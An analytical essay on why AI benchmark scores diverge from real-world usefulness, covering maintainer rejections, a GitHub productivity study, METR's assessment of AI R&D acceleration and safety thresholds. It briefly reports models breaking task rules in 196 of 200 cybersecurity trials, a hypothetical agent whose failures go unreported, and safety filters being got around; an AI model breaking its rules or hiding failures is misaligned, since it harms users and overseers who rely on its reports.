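Code that passes a benchmark's tests may still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a short summary of METR's research, reports that maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed SWE-bench's tests, because of their quality or because they broke the project's conventions. The figure is second-hand, but it fits Cognition's decision to grade FrontierCode by what maintainers would accept. Such rejections could also change rankings. For example, if one agent passes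 70% of tasks and maintainers accept half of those changes, while another passes 60% and they accept two thirds, the second agent produces more usable work, 40% of tasks against 35%.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study of what happens after code is written. It followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and used Microsoft's records to identify when each first used an AI tool. It then compared each new user with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier.

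The tools came in three generations: automatic completion of code, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that take a task and work alone. For developers who adopted all three, output rose as follows:

| What the developers produced | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
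| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this gap to "weak links", the steps that AI has sped up much less. People still have to review the code, combine it with other people's changes and decide when to publish.

They estimate how easily extra code can replace human effort at each stage. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if the two are useful only in fixed proportions and grows as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Their estimate is 0.25. If code X and human effort H count equally, output at one stage is then

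(½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3).

If X and H both start at 1 and an agent raises X to 2.8 while H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if X became infinite, output would be only 26% above where it started. The equal weights are illustrative, but the example shows how a much better coding model could then top every programming benchmark and add almost nothing further to what a company ships. To add more, it would have to write code that needs less review or take over some of the reviewing.

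Demirer and colleagues also looked for new software in four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen overall since mid-2025, though it has changed little in one marketplace. Total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data can't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, where the gains could be larger.

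Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so part of the effect could come from people starting to use them at the beginning of a busy period. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their previous 12 weeks of activity and found no similar effect for coding tools without AI, which makes this explanation less likely. Smaller studies of agents have had conflicting results. Demirer and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which agents made experienced developers 19% less productive, and two other studies that found gains of 35% to 40%.

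None of this tests whether a higher-ranked model leads to more finished work than a lower-ranked one. The closest evidence is that the effects changed around the dates of major model launches. A direct test would randomly assign developers to use either the first- or fifth-ranked model on a leaderboard, then count what they had released after six months and how much of it people still used.

Data from inside AI companies show a similar pattern, though they are harder to interpret. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam argues that figures from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in the companies' daily work than benchmarks suggest. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than METR's trend would predict. But employees decide which tasks to give AI, so the figures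 may also reflect their habits and caution. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has published less.

Anthropic employees with access to the company's strongest internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as before. These figures have different baselines, and the first comes from interviews and informal polls, but individual gains again seem to translate into a much smaller overall gain.

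Users' opinions can also differ from the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra got full marks on ARC-AGI-3, but Mowshowitz concluded in *AI #197* that the model had become more intelligent and in many ways less useful. He still does most of his work with Opus 5.5. This is one person's experience, but it matches the AA-Briefcase ranking, where Opus 5.5 is second and Astra isn't in the top 15.

### What benchmark tasks leave out

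Benchmark tasks have to be gradable, which excludes much of what makes work difficult. Sun and colleagues would reject the task "Design an RPG game with monsters" because nobody could check the result objectively, but they would accept reproducing an existing game in a particular program, because a script can compare the copy with the original. That task leaves out deciding what would be fun, which someone in a real games studio has to do first.

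METR has started to test this kind of judgement. In the November update that put public models' time horizons at up to 27 hours, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. So a model that can complete more than a day's programming can still be a poor choice for deciding what to program.

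Deciding what to do was also the main problem on Agents' Last Exam. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Opus 4.7's failures in Claude Code to misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach. Because the agent lacked knowledge of the field, it often improvised a script instead of using the software a professional would.

Most benchmarks also make the agent work alone, but in real work a colleague can answer its questions or stop it when it goes in the wrong direction. An agent that ranks third on its own might rank first with a colleague if it asks good questions. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) therefore tests agents both on their own and with a simulated user who guides them. It also warns that usage records can't replace such tests, because the records include experiments and closely supervised work and don't show whether the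 result was correct.

AA-Briefcase also doesn't measure how early mistakes affect later work in a long project. Its projects last several simulated weeks, and each week's tasks build on shared files, but the agent starts every task afresh and never receives its own earlier submissions. A mistake in the week-one financial model therefore doesn't affect the board presentation in week three. In a company it would, so an agent that makes few early mistakes would have a larger advantage there than its score reflects.

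Finally, most scores count all failures equally. Suppose agent A succeeds on 90% of tasks and agent B on 80%, and each success saves $100. A's failures go unnoticed and cost $1,000 each, while B reports its failures, which cost $50 each in staff time. On average, A loses $10 per task and B saves $70, so only the lower-ranked agent is worth using. AutomationBench-AA's guardrails address part of this problem. In GDPx's alignment tests, models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials, which is a reason for caution even when an agent gets the right result.

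### Rank and level

A model's rank shows how it compares with other models, but not how much it can do. The top-ranked agent on the Remote Labor Index did acceptable work on 2.5% of projects in October 2025, and the top-ranked agent in November 2026 did so on 41.3%. Opus 5.5 ranks first on GDPx but fails 88% of the benchmark's tasks.

Safety thresholds depend on how capable models are, not how they rank. Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August the company said its models had not reached that point, and METR then spent 11 weeks checking. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR found that by October Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on tasks that are easy to measure, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's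 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra saying the threshold seems to have been crossed.

A public leaderboard could not have shown this, because it ranks only models that its operator can test, and METR's evidence included three internal models that were better than any public one. Mowshowitz writes that the public models alone allow a different reading, in which progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at the old rate. The threshold did not depend on whether Anthropic ranked first, second or third that month.

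Outsiders can check little of METR's conclusion. METR says in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks are better at showing the order of agents' abilities than the size of the differences between them. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the scale, but one point on a benchmark may reflect a small or an enormous improvement in ability. On this view, readers can more or less trust a leaderboard to rank agents, but not to measure how capable each one is.

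The objection applies to METR's estimate, which relies partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). This means progress has been 1.9 times as fast only if a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point lower down. METR expresses the result as about two years of earlier progress in one year. Years are a familiar unit, but the comparison still assumes that the earlier trend would have continued in a straight line.

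Lewis still sees a use for scores, since a rough level is enough for some thresholds. If a task is dangerous enough, such as designing a new weapon, any success matters. A 12% success rate is poor for ordinary work, but it would worry a safety team if the task were a serious cyberattack, since an attacker can try many times.

To show that a model is below such a threshold, a tester needs tasks that the model fails, and these are running out. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) already acknowledged in January that few of its tasks were too hard for the newest models. New tasks are expensive because people also have to complete them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* gives the example of 50 new tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. If two people do each task, the work takes 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

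A failed test can also understate what a model can do. GPT-5.4 passed 7.2% of Agents' Last Exam in Codex and 20.5% in OpenClaw, so a safety team that tried only Codex would have measured about a third of the higher pass rate. Safety filters also hide ability, and someone may later get around them. The relevant result for a safety threshold is therefore the best one a determined user could get, even though a fair ranking would test every model under the same conditions.

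OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggests that companies compare their models' capabilities by perplexity and base shared safety standards on it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 4 means that the model is on average as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. Its advantage is that it doesn't need tasks, so nobody has to write harder and harder tests.

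Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* but points out that companies split text into tokens differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Perplexity also covers only the first stage of training, before a model learns to reason at length and use tools. On OpenAI's own chart, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5.2 from late 2025 are close together, although only the later model could do much of the work that agent benchmarks test.
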